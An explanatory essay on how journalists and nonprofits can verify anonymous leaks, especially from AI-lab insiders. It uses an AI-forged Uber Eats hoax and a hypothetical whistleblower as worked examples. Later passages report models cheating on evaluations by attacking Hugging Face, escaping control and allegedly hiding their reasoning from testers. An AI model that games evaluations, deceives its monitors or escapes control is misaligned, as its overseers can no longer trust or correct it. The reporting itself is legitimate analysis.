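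Newton asked for anything else that would support the allegations. The next morning the man sent an 18-page paper titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It had "Confidential" printed across every page, a date in October 2024, and the name of a "Behavioral Economics Division" at Uber. Most of it described the design of the AI system behind the desperation score, with charts, diagrams and formulas. Newton had read many similar-looking AI papers, and this one fooled him at first.

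The man then asked Newton when he would publish, and said that other reporters had the document too, which was probably true. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes Alex Shultz of the newsletter Hard Reset, who had also exchanged messages with the man. Shultz wrote that the man was sending the document to journalists in the hope that one would publish it. When Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could explain the document, the man answered, "Not really".

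By now suspicious, Newton uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can look for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google puts into images its AI produces. Gemini reported that Google's AI had edited or generated most or all of the picture. Newton asked for the man's name and LinkedIn profile, and the man said goodbye and deleted his Signal account a few hours later. The Verge's *That viral Reddit post about food delivery apps was an AI scam* (2026) found the same watermark in a badge photo that the man had sent to its reporter. Uber denied both the allegations and the badge.

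Nobody has publicly identified him. Shultz thought he wanted to defame Uber Eats. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter about digital deception, told Newton he assumed it was a prank.

### Which clues were any good

Several things that look suspicious in hindsight would also be true of a genuine source such as Dana. She would be frightened and would refuse to give personal details. She might not name a colleague, because the colleague could tell Orrery that a reporter had called. Newton's demand for a name and a LinkedIn profile would probably have driven her away too.

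The man's spelling is also weak evidence. His Reddit post was in fluent English, while his messages and replies to comments were full of mistakes, which suggests AI wrote the post. But an honest engineer might use AI to tidy their English, and a source's report would show the same mismatch if someone rewrote it to hide her style.

Newton showed the paper to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who found various mistakes. He explained that such companies write narrowly focused documents about the results of their experiments, and don't write down plans to exploit people and evade regulators. The paper also supported every allegation in the Reddit post, even those unrelated to the score. Near the end, it proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying and arguments.

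One of the allegations could have been checked on the first day without knowing anything about the poster. Harry Campbell, who founded a website for drivers, told Restaurant Business that the claim about priority orders was verifiably false, because a driver carrying several orders must deliver the priority one first.

The engineer's rule has exceptions, because executives do sometimes put embarrassing things in writing. Mint's *OpenAI leaked memo slams Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a four-page memo that Anthropic had overstated its annual revenue rate by about $8 billion. The memo, which leaked in 2026, was obviously meant to rally OpenAI's staff against a competitor. People write real documents to get some job done, so these usually support an accusation only in passing, as a line like "eval 7: fail (see note)" would.

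Fabricated evidence tends to support its claim more directly than genuine evidence does. In an experiment reported in *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognised about 99% of fabricated evidence as directly or indirectly supporting the false claim it was made for. Human experts judged that 90% of it clearly supported the claim, even though its accuracy was hard to check. These figures cover only fabricated evidence, and plenty of genuine evidence supports a claim just as clearly. A document that confirms everything is therefore a reason to look harder, but it isn't proof of forgery. A forger who knows this can also ask the AI for less conclusive evidence.

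### Effort used to be evidence

Newton wrote that for most of his career he would have found the paper highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to put together. Few people would write 18 technical pages to trick a reporter. AI can now produce such a report in minutes and a badge in seconds. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on AI in science, argues similarly that a convincing appearance is evidence only as long as convincing things tend to be true, and that AI models learn to produce whatever people find plausible.

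Suppose 20% of genuine insiders would send an internal document. When a forgery took two weeks, perhaps 1% of hoaxers sent one, so an insider was 20 times as likely as a hoaxer to send a document, a likelihood ratio of 20. If a forgery now takes ten minutes and 40% of hoaxers send one, the ratio falls to 0.5, and sending a document counts slightly against the sender. These figures are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but the ratio has certainly fallen. The nonprofit should therefore give Dana little credit for having a memo, and judge it by whether it contains anything an outsider couldn't have known or made up.

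Forgery is much older than AI. Newton recalled the documents about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard that misled the television programme *60 Minutes* in 2004. In 2017 Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign and mixed in fakes, which the real emails made more believable. A recipient who has confirmed one document in a batch should still check the others.

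AI has mainly made forgery available to people with little time or motive. Mantzarlis warned that such people can now tie up reporters with forgeries good enough to need checking. Newton spent hours on the paper, time he could have given to a real source.

### Watermarks

SynthID adds an invisible watermark to an image, which Google's software can detect. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that Google's AI was involved, but its absence is very weak evidence that the image is genuine, because a forger may have used another company's image generator. If 30% of forgers use Google's tools and the check catches all of them, the other 70% still pass. A photo of a genuine badge would then be only about 1.4 times as likely to pass as a forged one (1 ÷ 0.7).

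A watermark can also have an innocent explanation. Gemini's answer covered images that Google's AI had edited as well as generated, and a real employee might use an AI photo editor to remove her name from a badge. The wording "most or all" makes this explanation less likely if she only blurred a small area, but the recipient should still ask for the original photo before accusing anyone.

Asking a chatbot whether an image looks fake is a much weaker test than checking for a watermark. The Verge corrected its article because it had first cited Gemini's written comments on the badge as the evidence, rather than the watermark. Newton noted that AI systems are notoriously bad at recognising their own output.

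The February letter that Google and OpenAI employees signed came out only weeks after the hoax, and its organisers accepted photographs of badges. The reviewers could have run the same check on those photographs, but it would have caught only forgeries made with Google's tools.

### Text detectors

Text detectors estimate how closely a piece of writing resembles AI output. The Verge ran the Reddit post through five detectors and three chatbots. Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram, Gemini and Claude rated it likely to be AI-written, ZeroGPT and QuillBot rated it human, and ChatGPT gave no clear answer. A reporter who used only QuillBot would have had no warning that the post might be AI-written.

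Detectors can be better than people at spotting AI-generated text. *Phantom Evidence* cites an experiment in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for real ones, while a detector identified the generated abstracts with high accuracy. However, the experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, and nobody had edited the abstracts to hide their origin.

A single accuracy figure is also a poor guide to whether a detector is safe to use on reports from insiders. As *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) points out, these scores often weight all errors equally, although their consequences can be very different. The nonprofit may waste a few days on a fake that the detector misses, since it would still check the claim before publishing, but a false alarm may lead it to discard a true warning.

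Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not separate hoaxes from honest reports, because honest people use AI to write too. Suppose the nonprofit receives 200 reports, of which 20 are AI-written hoaxes and 180 are honest. If a third of the honest senders used AI to improve their English or disguise their style, the detector flags 60 honest reports along with the 20 hoaxes, so three quarters of the reports it flags are honest.

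### Provenance records and file details

Another approach is to mark genuine files instead of fake ones. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for this. A camera or editing program that follows the standard records how it made or changed a file, ties the record to the file with a hash of its contents, and signs the record.

A file's provenance record is normally part of its metadata, the information stored alongside the contents, and is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, many websites and messaging apps discard it, and a forger can delete it. Most genuine files never had one, so its absence proves nothing. A valid record doesn't prove much about the subject of a photo either, since a camera will sign a photo of a screen showing a forged memo.

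The record can also expose the source. If Dana photographs the test results at 16:42 on a Tuesday and the record includes the time and her phone model, Orrery can look up who had the results open then. If she removes the record, she loses the evidence that the photo is genuine, just as redacting a signed email invalidates its signature.

Older checks still catch careless forgers. A file's metadata may give a creation date that contradicts the date on the page, or name software that the company doesn't use. The layout may be wrong, as in the satirical Epstein email with two subject lines. In the hoaxer's case, a reporter could have searched LinkedIn for anyone who had ever worked in the "Behavioral Economics Division". But a forger with a genuine Orrery memo to copy could get the fonts, headings and team names right. Missing metadata shouldn't count against a source, because a careful one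 will remove it to protect herself.

### Supposed insiders at AI companies

Fakes about AI companies have also been presented as employee leaks. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, screenshots spread of a Reddit thread by a supposedly frustrated employee whose advertisement for OpenAI had not run. According to The Verge (2026), the employee had apparently leaked the whole video by accident. The video showed the actor Alexander Skarsgård with earbuds and a shiny orb that looked like OpenAI's first hardware device. OpenAI's spokesperson called it "totally fake", and the company confirmed to Marketing Brew (2026) that it was a hoax.

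Skarsgård's representatives, however, told Business Insider that he really had starred in the video, and sent a behind-the-scenes clip. Three content creators also told the outlet that a marketing agency had offered to pay them to post about an OpenAI campaign. Someone had apparently paid for an actor, a film crew and publicity, so even an expensive leak can be false. The advertisement was fake in the sense that it wasn't OpenAI's, as the company had said, but it wasn't AI-generated.

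Before the Super Bowl, a made-up story on X claimed that OpenAI had changed its advertisement at the last minute. OpenAI's marketing chief said that someone had built a fake website for the story in the style of the trade publication Ad Age. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, reported that the journalist whose name was on the article publicly denied writing it. Asking the named author is a good check that takes almost no effort, and a recipient can use it on any document that names its author, provided that contacting the author doesn't put the source at risk.

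Other fakes involve documents that only the company can check. In June 2024 a post on X appeared to expose a Russian propaganda account by showing an error message about expired ChatGPT credits. OpenAI's *Fake Russian "troll" error message* (2024) reported that the message could not have come from its models and that the account behind the post was probably American. OpenAI could compare the message with its own systems, which outsiders couldn't do.

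Some accounts on X build a reputation as insiders by making predictions. One, known as Jimmy Apples, started a rumour that OpenAI had secretly achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. On the forum LessWrong, a user called Jorterder investigated and concluded that Jimmy Apples was a credible insider. Someone replied that Jimmy Apples deleted his posts every few months, so the evidence for his past successes was shaky, and that a trick used by sports fans could explain them. The reply didn't describe the trick, but it is presumably to post a prediction for every possible result and delete the wrong ones afterwards. For example, someone who posts all eight possible sets of answers to three yes-or-no questions is certain to have one perfect prediction.

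The LessWrong exchange doesn't establish whether the account's owner ever worked at OpenAI. Publishing hashes of his predictions in advance wouldn't have settled this, because he could have published eight hashes and revealed the text behind only one. Readers need a complete record of an account's posts, including the deleted ones, to judge how often it is right.

Rumours about AGI didn't need an insider to spread. When they went viral again in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and told fans to cut their expectations "100x", according to Fortune (2025). Agreement among many accounts is poor evidence, because ten accounts that confirm a leak may all belong to one person. Altman later remarked that language models seemed to be running a lot of accounts on X, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discovers there really are a lot of LLM-run* reported, though that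 was only his impression.

The food-delivery hoaxer's spelling suggests that he typed his own messages. A better-organised hoaxer could have an AI model talk to fifty reporters at once in perfect English. A video call offers some protection against this, but less than it used to. After fraudsters deceived the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, Arup's chief information officer tried making one of himself. It took him about 45 minutes with free software, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *From deepfakes to digital trust*.

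### Dismissing a genuine leak as a fake

Forgeries that are easy to make also help people who want to deny the truth. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can claim that real evidence is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend."

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with over 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real evidence misinformation. People read about or watched a real politician's embarrassing remarks and then saw the politician's supposed response. When the evidence was text, politicians who falsely claimed misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. According to Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, the gain was not limited to one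 party's voters. With video, the results were weaker and inconclusive. In a further experiment, a fact-check could wipe out the gain.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a stronger effect with video in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026). They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two US politicians slurring a speech. Half then read a statement in which the politician called the clip a deepfake, and half read an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians who lied scored about 4.2 and those who apologised about 3.0.

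That gap may overstate how well the lie worked. The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so part of the difference could come from the harm an apology does. The lie did make people more inclined to believe the video was fake, but that belief accounted for only about a sixth of the effect (0.20 of 1.22 points). For one of the two politicians, even people who had read an apology were on average undecided about whether the video was real.

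These experiments concern politicians and voters, and most participants in the German one were students. The results still suggest that a leaked memo is easier to deny than a video, and leaks from AI developers are mostly text. Without lying, Orrery could tell reporters that it "cannot authenticate" Dana's memo and that AI fakes are common.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which discusses trials at the International Criminal Court, notes that claiming evidence is AI-made can help a party even if the judges are ultimately not persuaded, for instance by shifting the work of proving authenticity to the other side. That work is dangerous for a whistleblower. Orrery can cast doubt on the memo with one sentence, but Dana might have to hand over the original file or come forward to defend it.

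Better provenance tools could make this worse for anyone who can't use them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability a reasonable viewer would assign to a genuine unsigned recording being fake. Suppose that 80 of every 100 recordings are genuine and that no fake has a valid signature. If 10% of the genuine recordings are signed, 72 genuine and 20 fake recordings are unsigned, so an unsigned recording has a 22% chance of being fake. If 90% are signed, only 8 genuine recordings are unsigned alongside the 20 fakes, and the chance rises to 71%. The paper describes this as a penalty for not signing, which would also fall on a source who removed the signature to protect herself.

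Recipients can limit the damage by asking the company about the facts instead of the document. If Orrery says that the memo looks fake, the nonprofit can ask whether the model failed the spring test. A refusal to answer doesn't prove the claim, but a flat denial commits the company to a statement that could later turn out false. Companies also deny claims regardless of the evidence. DoorDash's head of corporate affairs told Axios that the company would have responded to the Reddit post the same way had it known that AI had written it.

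### What is still expensive to forge

AI makes it easy to forge evidence that is convincing only because of how it looks or reads, but it doesn't give a forger Orrery's secret signing key. An email with a valid DKIM signature is therefore still good evidence, while a screenshot of the same email isn't.

The same reasoning explains which tests of a live source still work. Reporters sometimes ask a source to photograph a badge beside a handwritten word of the reporter's choosing. This used to stop people who had found a badge picture online, but an image generator can now add the word. The grocery list test from the Harvard lab also relies on an unpredictable request, but the answer has to pass through the company's mail server, which an outsider doesn't control.

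Unpublished facts are also hard to forge if the recipient can check them. An AI model can write a plausible description of Orrery's safety team from its published papers and job advertisements. It has no access to the fact that the team moved its Thursday meeting to Monday in March unless someone has told it or published it. A former employee could confirm a detail like this without learning what the source is reporting. A hoaxer might guess one such detail but is unlikely to guess five.

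A group of real people with checkable careers is even harder to fake. Axios interviewed over two dozen such people for its report on OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) described disagreement among them about whether people could keep control of ever more powerful models. A hoaxer could invent two dozen text conversations in an afternoon, but it would take years to invent two dozen people who each have former colleagues, old conference talks and a phone number that a reporter already knew. Two dozen strangers on Signal wouldn't protect against a hoax, because the protection comes from checking who the people are.

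Meeting in person remains one of the strongest tests. A forger would have to send an actor who could answer an expert's questions for an hour. Few pranksters would do that, though whoever paid for the Skarsgård video might. Meeting is also one of the riskiest tests for a genuine source, who has to show her face to someone she may never have met.

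## Corroborating the claim itself

Suppose the nonprofit has met Dana, a former colleague has confirmed that she works on Orrery's safety team, and her memo shows no sign of forgery. She could still be wrong about the failed test or the concealment, so the nonprofit needs evidence of what happened that doesn't depend on her word. Journalists have long looked for such evidence, and several news organisations publish their rules.

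### Newsroom rules

The Associated Press, a news agency, lets its reporters use anonymous material only on three conditions (AP, 2024). The material must be information, not opinion or speculation, and vital to the story. AP must have no other way to get it. The source must be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. These conditions would exclude an Orrery employee who thinks the company is reckless, as well as a salesperson who heard about the test over lunch. AP also routinely requires more than one independent source and a manager's approval.

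For years, AP has told reporters to ask how sources know what they claim. The 2008 edition of its rules allows a single source only in rare cases, when someone in authority gives information so detailed that nobody could doubt it. Such detail is now weaker evidence because a forger can get it from an AI model in minutes.

Under Reuters' *Standards & Values*, reporters weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and try to disprove a story as well as prove it. Reuters publishes a story based on a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases and with special authorisation, and the source must be trusted and have direct knowledge. Reporters may not write "sources" when they have only one.

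The New York Times added another check in a 2016 memo, which Poynter (2016) published. If a story's main news comes entirely from anonymous sources, the department head must present it in advance to one of three top editors and explain why it needs approval. Including the story in a batch of summaries does not meet this requirement.

These checks protect readers, but they can also reveal the source's name to more people. The department head at the Times should be ready to tell the top editor who the source is, and a Reuters reporter must name a source to a supervisor who has a legitimate editorial reason to ask. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* column advises that the source and journalist both understand the terms of their agreement, so Dana should ask who will learn her name before she gives it.

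### Dana's report, claim by claim

An insider's report usually contains several claims, and the source may know each one in a different way. Suppose Dana ran the test and attended the meeting where managers discussed the published report.

| Claim | How Dana knows | What could corroborate it |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed eval 7 in the spring | She ran the test | The raw results, or another engineer who saw them |
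| Nobody later repeated the test and got a pass | She never heard of a rerun | Records of later tests, or someone who would have run them |
| The published report leaves out the failure | She read it | The published report |
| Managers left it out to hide it | She heard a manager say so | Someone else from the meeting, or notes of it |

Dana might not mention the second claim, because she takes it for granted. It is the weakest of the four, and if it is false, the fourth probably is too.

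The nonprofit should begin with her **basis of knowledge** for each claim, asking what she saw herself, what someone told her and what she concluded. For the meeting, it needs the manager's words as she remembers them, because "we'll leave that out for now" and "nobody outside can know about this" support very different allegations. It should also ask how the managers would defend themselves. An engineer who was there can usually answer, and the nonprofit can use her answer to decide what to check next.

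**Questions that only an insider could answer** work best when they concern the claim. Dana should know how many attempts eval 7 allows, what score counts as a pass and who set that score. A former member of the team could confirm her answers. Some interviewers also ask about something that doesn't exist, such as a follow-up test with an invented name, to see whether the source plays along. Reuters doesn't let its journalists obtain news by deception, so a reporter there might avoid this. An open question to which the reporter already knows the answer tests the source in much the same way. "I don't know" is often a good sign, since few engineers know everything about their company. The food-delivery hoaxer, by contrast, supplied a paper that supported every one of his allegations.

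The nonprofit then needs a second source who did not learn the story from Dana. It should ask this person a broad question, such as how the spring tests went, before mentioning eval 7 or a failure, because someone who hears Dana's account first may simply agree with it. It should also ask when and from whom the second source learned of the failure, and trace the story to its origin. Two engineers who read the same message from Dana add nothing to her account. The most useful second source may be someone likely to disagree, such as the engineer who would have run any repeat test.

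**Public traces** can also support a claim. If Orrery's report on its previous model listed twelve safety tests and the new one lists eleven, anyone can see that something is missing. Papers, job advertisements and listed companies' filings can also confirm that a team or project exists. But a hoaxer can build a story around the same public information, so a trace is stronger evidence if it appears after the insider's report. If Dana writes in June that Orrery plans to drop eval 7 from all its future reports, and the next report leaves it out, an outsider would have needed a lucky guess to predict that.

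Finally, **an expert should read the documents**, as a former engineer did for Platformer with the hoaxer's paper. For Dana's memo, the expert should look for innocent explanations as well as errors. "Fail" could mean that the model gave dangerous instructions once in 200 attempts, or that the testing software crashed. The nonprofit should not tell the expert which answer it hopes for.

### Grading the source and the information separately

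British naval intelligence developed a way to record such judgements during the Second World War, and NATO forces still use a version of it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
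| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth unknown |

Almost every new anonymous source starts at F, because the letter mostly reflects a track record and a whistleblower may report only once, so an F is not a bad grade. An F source can still supply information that deserves a 1. HonestAGI's comparison of Huawei's and Alibaba's models comes close to a 1, since anyone can repeat the calculation. Yann LeCun's remark about the Llama 4 results deserves a high letter but only a middling number, because he had little to do with the model.

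Studies found that military users tend to give matching grades, such as B2 or C3, as though a reliable source could only supply reliable information. The scale also doesn't record how the source knows the information. UK police use a newer scale to grade the source as reliable, untested or not reliable, and the information partly by whether the source knows it directly or indirectly. Dana's claim about the test result would count as direct knowledge, and a colleague's second-hand version of it as indirect.

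### The legal test for anonymous tips

US courts have had to decide when police may act on anonymous tips. Their rulings concern government searches and don't bind newspapers or nonprofits, which face a similar problem when they receive anonymous reports.

In the 1960s the Supreme Court considered separately how an informant knew something and why anyone should believe them. *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) replaced these two tests with a single judgement of all the circumstances. Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, had received an anonymous letter whose writer accused a married couple of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and fly home, and that her husband would fly down and drive the car back. Officers confirmed that he flew to Florida and set off north in the car the next morning, but his wife was with him. The Court still upheld the warrant to search their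 home, because a person who knew these plans had probably got them from the couple or from someone they trusted.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police in Miami that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three Black men there and saw no gun or suspicious behavior, but they searched the one in a plaid shirt and found a gun. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the search was unlawful. The description was accurate, but anyone who had passed the bus stop could have given it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality, not just in its tendency to identify" a person. The caller was right about the gun, but the Court considered only what the officers knew before the search.

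The names of Dana's managers, the code name of the model and the date of the meeting help the nonprofit work out whom she is accusing, as the plaid shirt helped police in *Florida v. J.L.* Any unpublished details also suggest that she has inside access, as the travel plans did in *Gates*. But a person with access can still make a false accusation. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), a caller had correctly predicted that a woman would drive towards a motel, and the Court upheld the police stop but called it a close case.

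*Navarette v. California* (2014) went further, by five votes to four. A 911 caller reported that a pickup truck had just run her off the road. Police found the truck, followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving, and then stopped it. The majority upheld the stop because the caller had seen the event herself, had reported it almost at once, and had used a system that could trace callers, which would discourage a liar. An untraceable source can't offer that last assurance, though a source whose lawyer keeps her name on file comes close.

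Police need only reasonable suspicion, a low standard, to stop a car. A tip that meets only that standard could justify a nonprofit making some phone calls, but not publishing an accusation.

### The letter about Q*

*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Reuters, November 2023) was published just after Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive, and relied on two unnamed people "familiar with the matter". It reported that several researchers had written to the board before it fired him, warning of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The story connected the letter with a project called Q*, whose model could solve maths problems at grade-school level. The sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances that led to the firing.

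Reuters disclosed that it had not seen the letter, that the people who wrote it had not replied, and that it could not verify what Q* could do. The sources did not specify the safety concerns in the letter, which makes it less likely that they had read it. One source said OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in an internal message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson said the message, from technology chief Mira Murati, had alerted staff to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy.

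Other outlets soon disputed the story. One person told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. 9to5Mac pointed out that this was just one person. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reported that the board had received no formal communication about Q*. The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking who said it was not clear that anyone had written a letter.

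The same people may have spoken to all three outlets, so the apparent majority of several sources against two may be misleading. The word "formal" also does not rule out an email or a conversation. On the other hand, critics were attacking the board for firing Altman without a proper explanation, and a letter about a threat to humanity would have provided one. People on the board's side therefore had some reason to confirm the story, which makes their denial more believable.

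The evidence that Q* existed is much better. The Information, a technology news site, described Q* without mentioning the letter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. When an interviewer asked Altman about Q* that month, he called it an "unfortunate leak".

Sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 gave more detail about the firing. Helen Toner, a former board member, described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had written fellow directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Reuters' sources may have heard a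 garbled account of this memo, though nobody has shown that they did. No copy of the researchers' letter has become public.

### The letter that Musk shared

The letter against Altman and Greg Brockman that Elon Musk shared the same month is a weaker case, because nobody vouched for its authors. After traffic from a link on the forum Hacker News took down the original page, someone else put a copy on GitHub. That person told Gizmodo that the letter's authors had sent their thanks, but also reported not knowing whether the letter was authentic. According to Newton in Platformer, the board never received this letter either.

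Gizmodo found no evidence that the letter was real but noted its "oddly specific details". According to the letter, about half of OpenAI's staff left between January 2018 and July 2020, and the company fired some people just before Thanksgiving 2019 for questioning secret projects. It also accused Altman of ordering IT staff to investigate colleagues, including Sutskever, without management's knowledge.

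Outsiders could have roughly checked the first claim by counting LinkedIn profiles. However, losing half the staff in 30 months works out to about 24% a year, which is high but not extraordinary for a young technology company. It also wouldn't confirm the authors' allegation that managers had pushed people out. To check the other claims, a reporter would have needed the IT staff or the people who lost their jobs. The names and dates were therefore much like the plaid shirt. Some of the background was also public, and the authors listed two magazine articles about OpenAI as further reading.

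The 2026 testimony was similar in theme to the letter. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that his memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had first raised the matter with the independent directors, who asked him to collect supporting screenshots even though they knew who he was and how he knew. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The letter similarly complained that Altman had made conflicting promises of computing power to research projects.

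This makes the complaint more plausible but reveals little about who wrote the letter. The board had publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour four days before the date on the letter, so a hoaxer would have known which theme to choose. Murati also said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and Sutskever later regretted his part in the firing, though the letter's readers might have concluded that Altman should go. The letter rated F6 on the intelligence scale in 2023, and most of its specific allegations still do.

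### Meta's chatbot guidelines

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots had permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Unlike with the Q* story, Reuters had the document the report was based on, a set of standards more than 200 pages long. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

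Readers didn't have to trust a source. For them the report was close to F1, meaning an unknown source but confirmed information. Meta probably had little choice but to confirm the information, because many employees must have read the standards and could have contradicted a denial. If Reuters had held a copy of the Q* letter, it could have asked OpenAI a similarly precise question, although quoting a document to a company can endanger whoever leaked it.

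Meta confirmed the text of the rules, but not the motives behind them. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, which is hard to reconcile with Stone's description of the passages as errors. How they came to approve them isn't public. The confirmation also didn't show how often chatbots behaved this way, but outsiders could test that. Horwitz had already done so at the Wall Street Journal that April, when testers posing as minors got Meta's chatbots to take part in sexual conversations. The document later showed that employees had permitted some of this behavior in writing.

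### Unreleased models in 2026

Mills's November 2026 report draws on more than two dozen sources. Employees are the best evidence of what employees think, so these sources make a strong case that concern is common at Anthropic and OpenAI. They are weaker evidence that internal models conceal their reasoning, which few of them may have seen first-hand.

According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither statement confirms or denies that the models deceived their testers.

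Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* explained that one of the sources' concerns was reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests and may learn to cheat. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that its models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. This shows that models at one of the two companies have cheated and escaped control, but not that the newest models write false explanations for human monitors.

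Axios also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem unsolved since 1859. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without access to the model, so outsiders can test part of the claim that the unreleased models are very powerful. The claim that people can't control them still rests on the insiders' word.

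The story gained supporters quickly, but few of them added evidence. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI developers began to change in June, but he may know some of the same people who spoke to Axios.

Another case from 2026 shows how narrow a company's confirmation can be. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information". Casar thought the company was punishing whistleblowers, but OpenAI did not reveal what the researchers had shared or with whom, so the public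 can't tell whether they had reported a danger.

### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can test how a released model behaves. Suppose Dana's memo records that the model gave forbidden instructions in 8% of attempts at eval 7. After the release, a university group makes 100 similar attempts and gets no forbidden instructions. If the rate were still 8%, the chance of this would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The memo could be wrong, but Orrery may also have retrained the model since the spring or put a filter in front of it. The group's result is therefore much stronger evidence about the released product than about the test Dana ran.

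Rarer failures take more attempts to detect. If the rate were 1%, the group would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 attempts, and it would need about 300 attempts to cut that chance to 5%. Orrery can also change a model from one day to the next if the model runs on its own servers. If it had published the parameters, as Meta did with Llama 4, anyone could keep testing the same version.

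If the group got forbidden instructions in 8 of its 100 attempts, it would have good evidence that the model was unsafe, but it still would not know whether managers had seen the spring result or why they left it out.

A skipped internal review is harder to detect, because an unreviewed model can behave exactly like one that passed. In June 2024, when current and former employees published "A Right to Warn", the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made one specific complaint to the New York Times. Some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). Microsoft denied it at the time, and running searches on Bing could not have settled the question.

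Murati's testimony about another model shows how easily an honest insider could get such a claim wrong. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to bypass an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Murati had compared Altman's account with that of another executive, Jason Kwon, and found that they did not match. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board (TechYes, 2026). An engineer who had heard only Altman's account could have sincerely told a journalist that the model had skipped its review.

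Outsiders can sometimes check a claim using published dates. Suppose Orrery's published policy requires ten working days for a safety review, and its report on the model lists the final version as ready on 3 June and released on 9 June. Orrery either broke its policy or published a wrong date. If the company publishes no dates, the recipient needs another insider who knows about the review, or an authority that can demand the records.

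## When checking a report reveals who made it

To corroborate Dana's claims, the nonprofit has to ask people questions, and each question reveals something about the report. If a question reaches Orrery, the security team can compare it with company records. The riskiest steps are showing a document to the employer, quoting it exactly, asking for comment on a detail that few people know, and opening an inquiry soon after a report arrives.

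### Reality Winner and The Intercept

In May 2017 someone anonymously mailed The Intercept, an online news outlet, a top-secret US National Security Agency (NSA) report on Russian military hackers' attacks on American voting systems. According to The Intercept (2018), the FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor at an NSA facility in Georgia, on 3 June, two days before the outlet published its story, and she was later sentenced to 63 months in prison.

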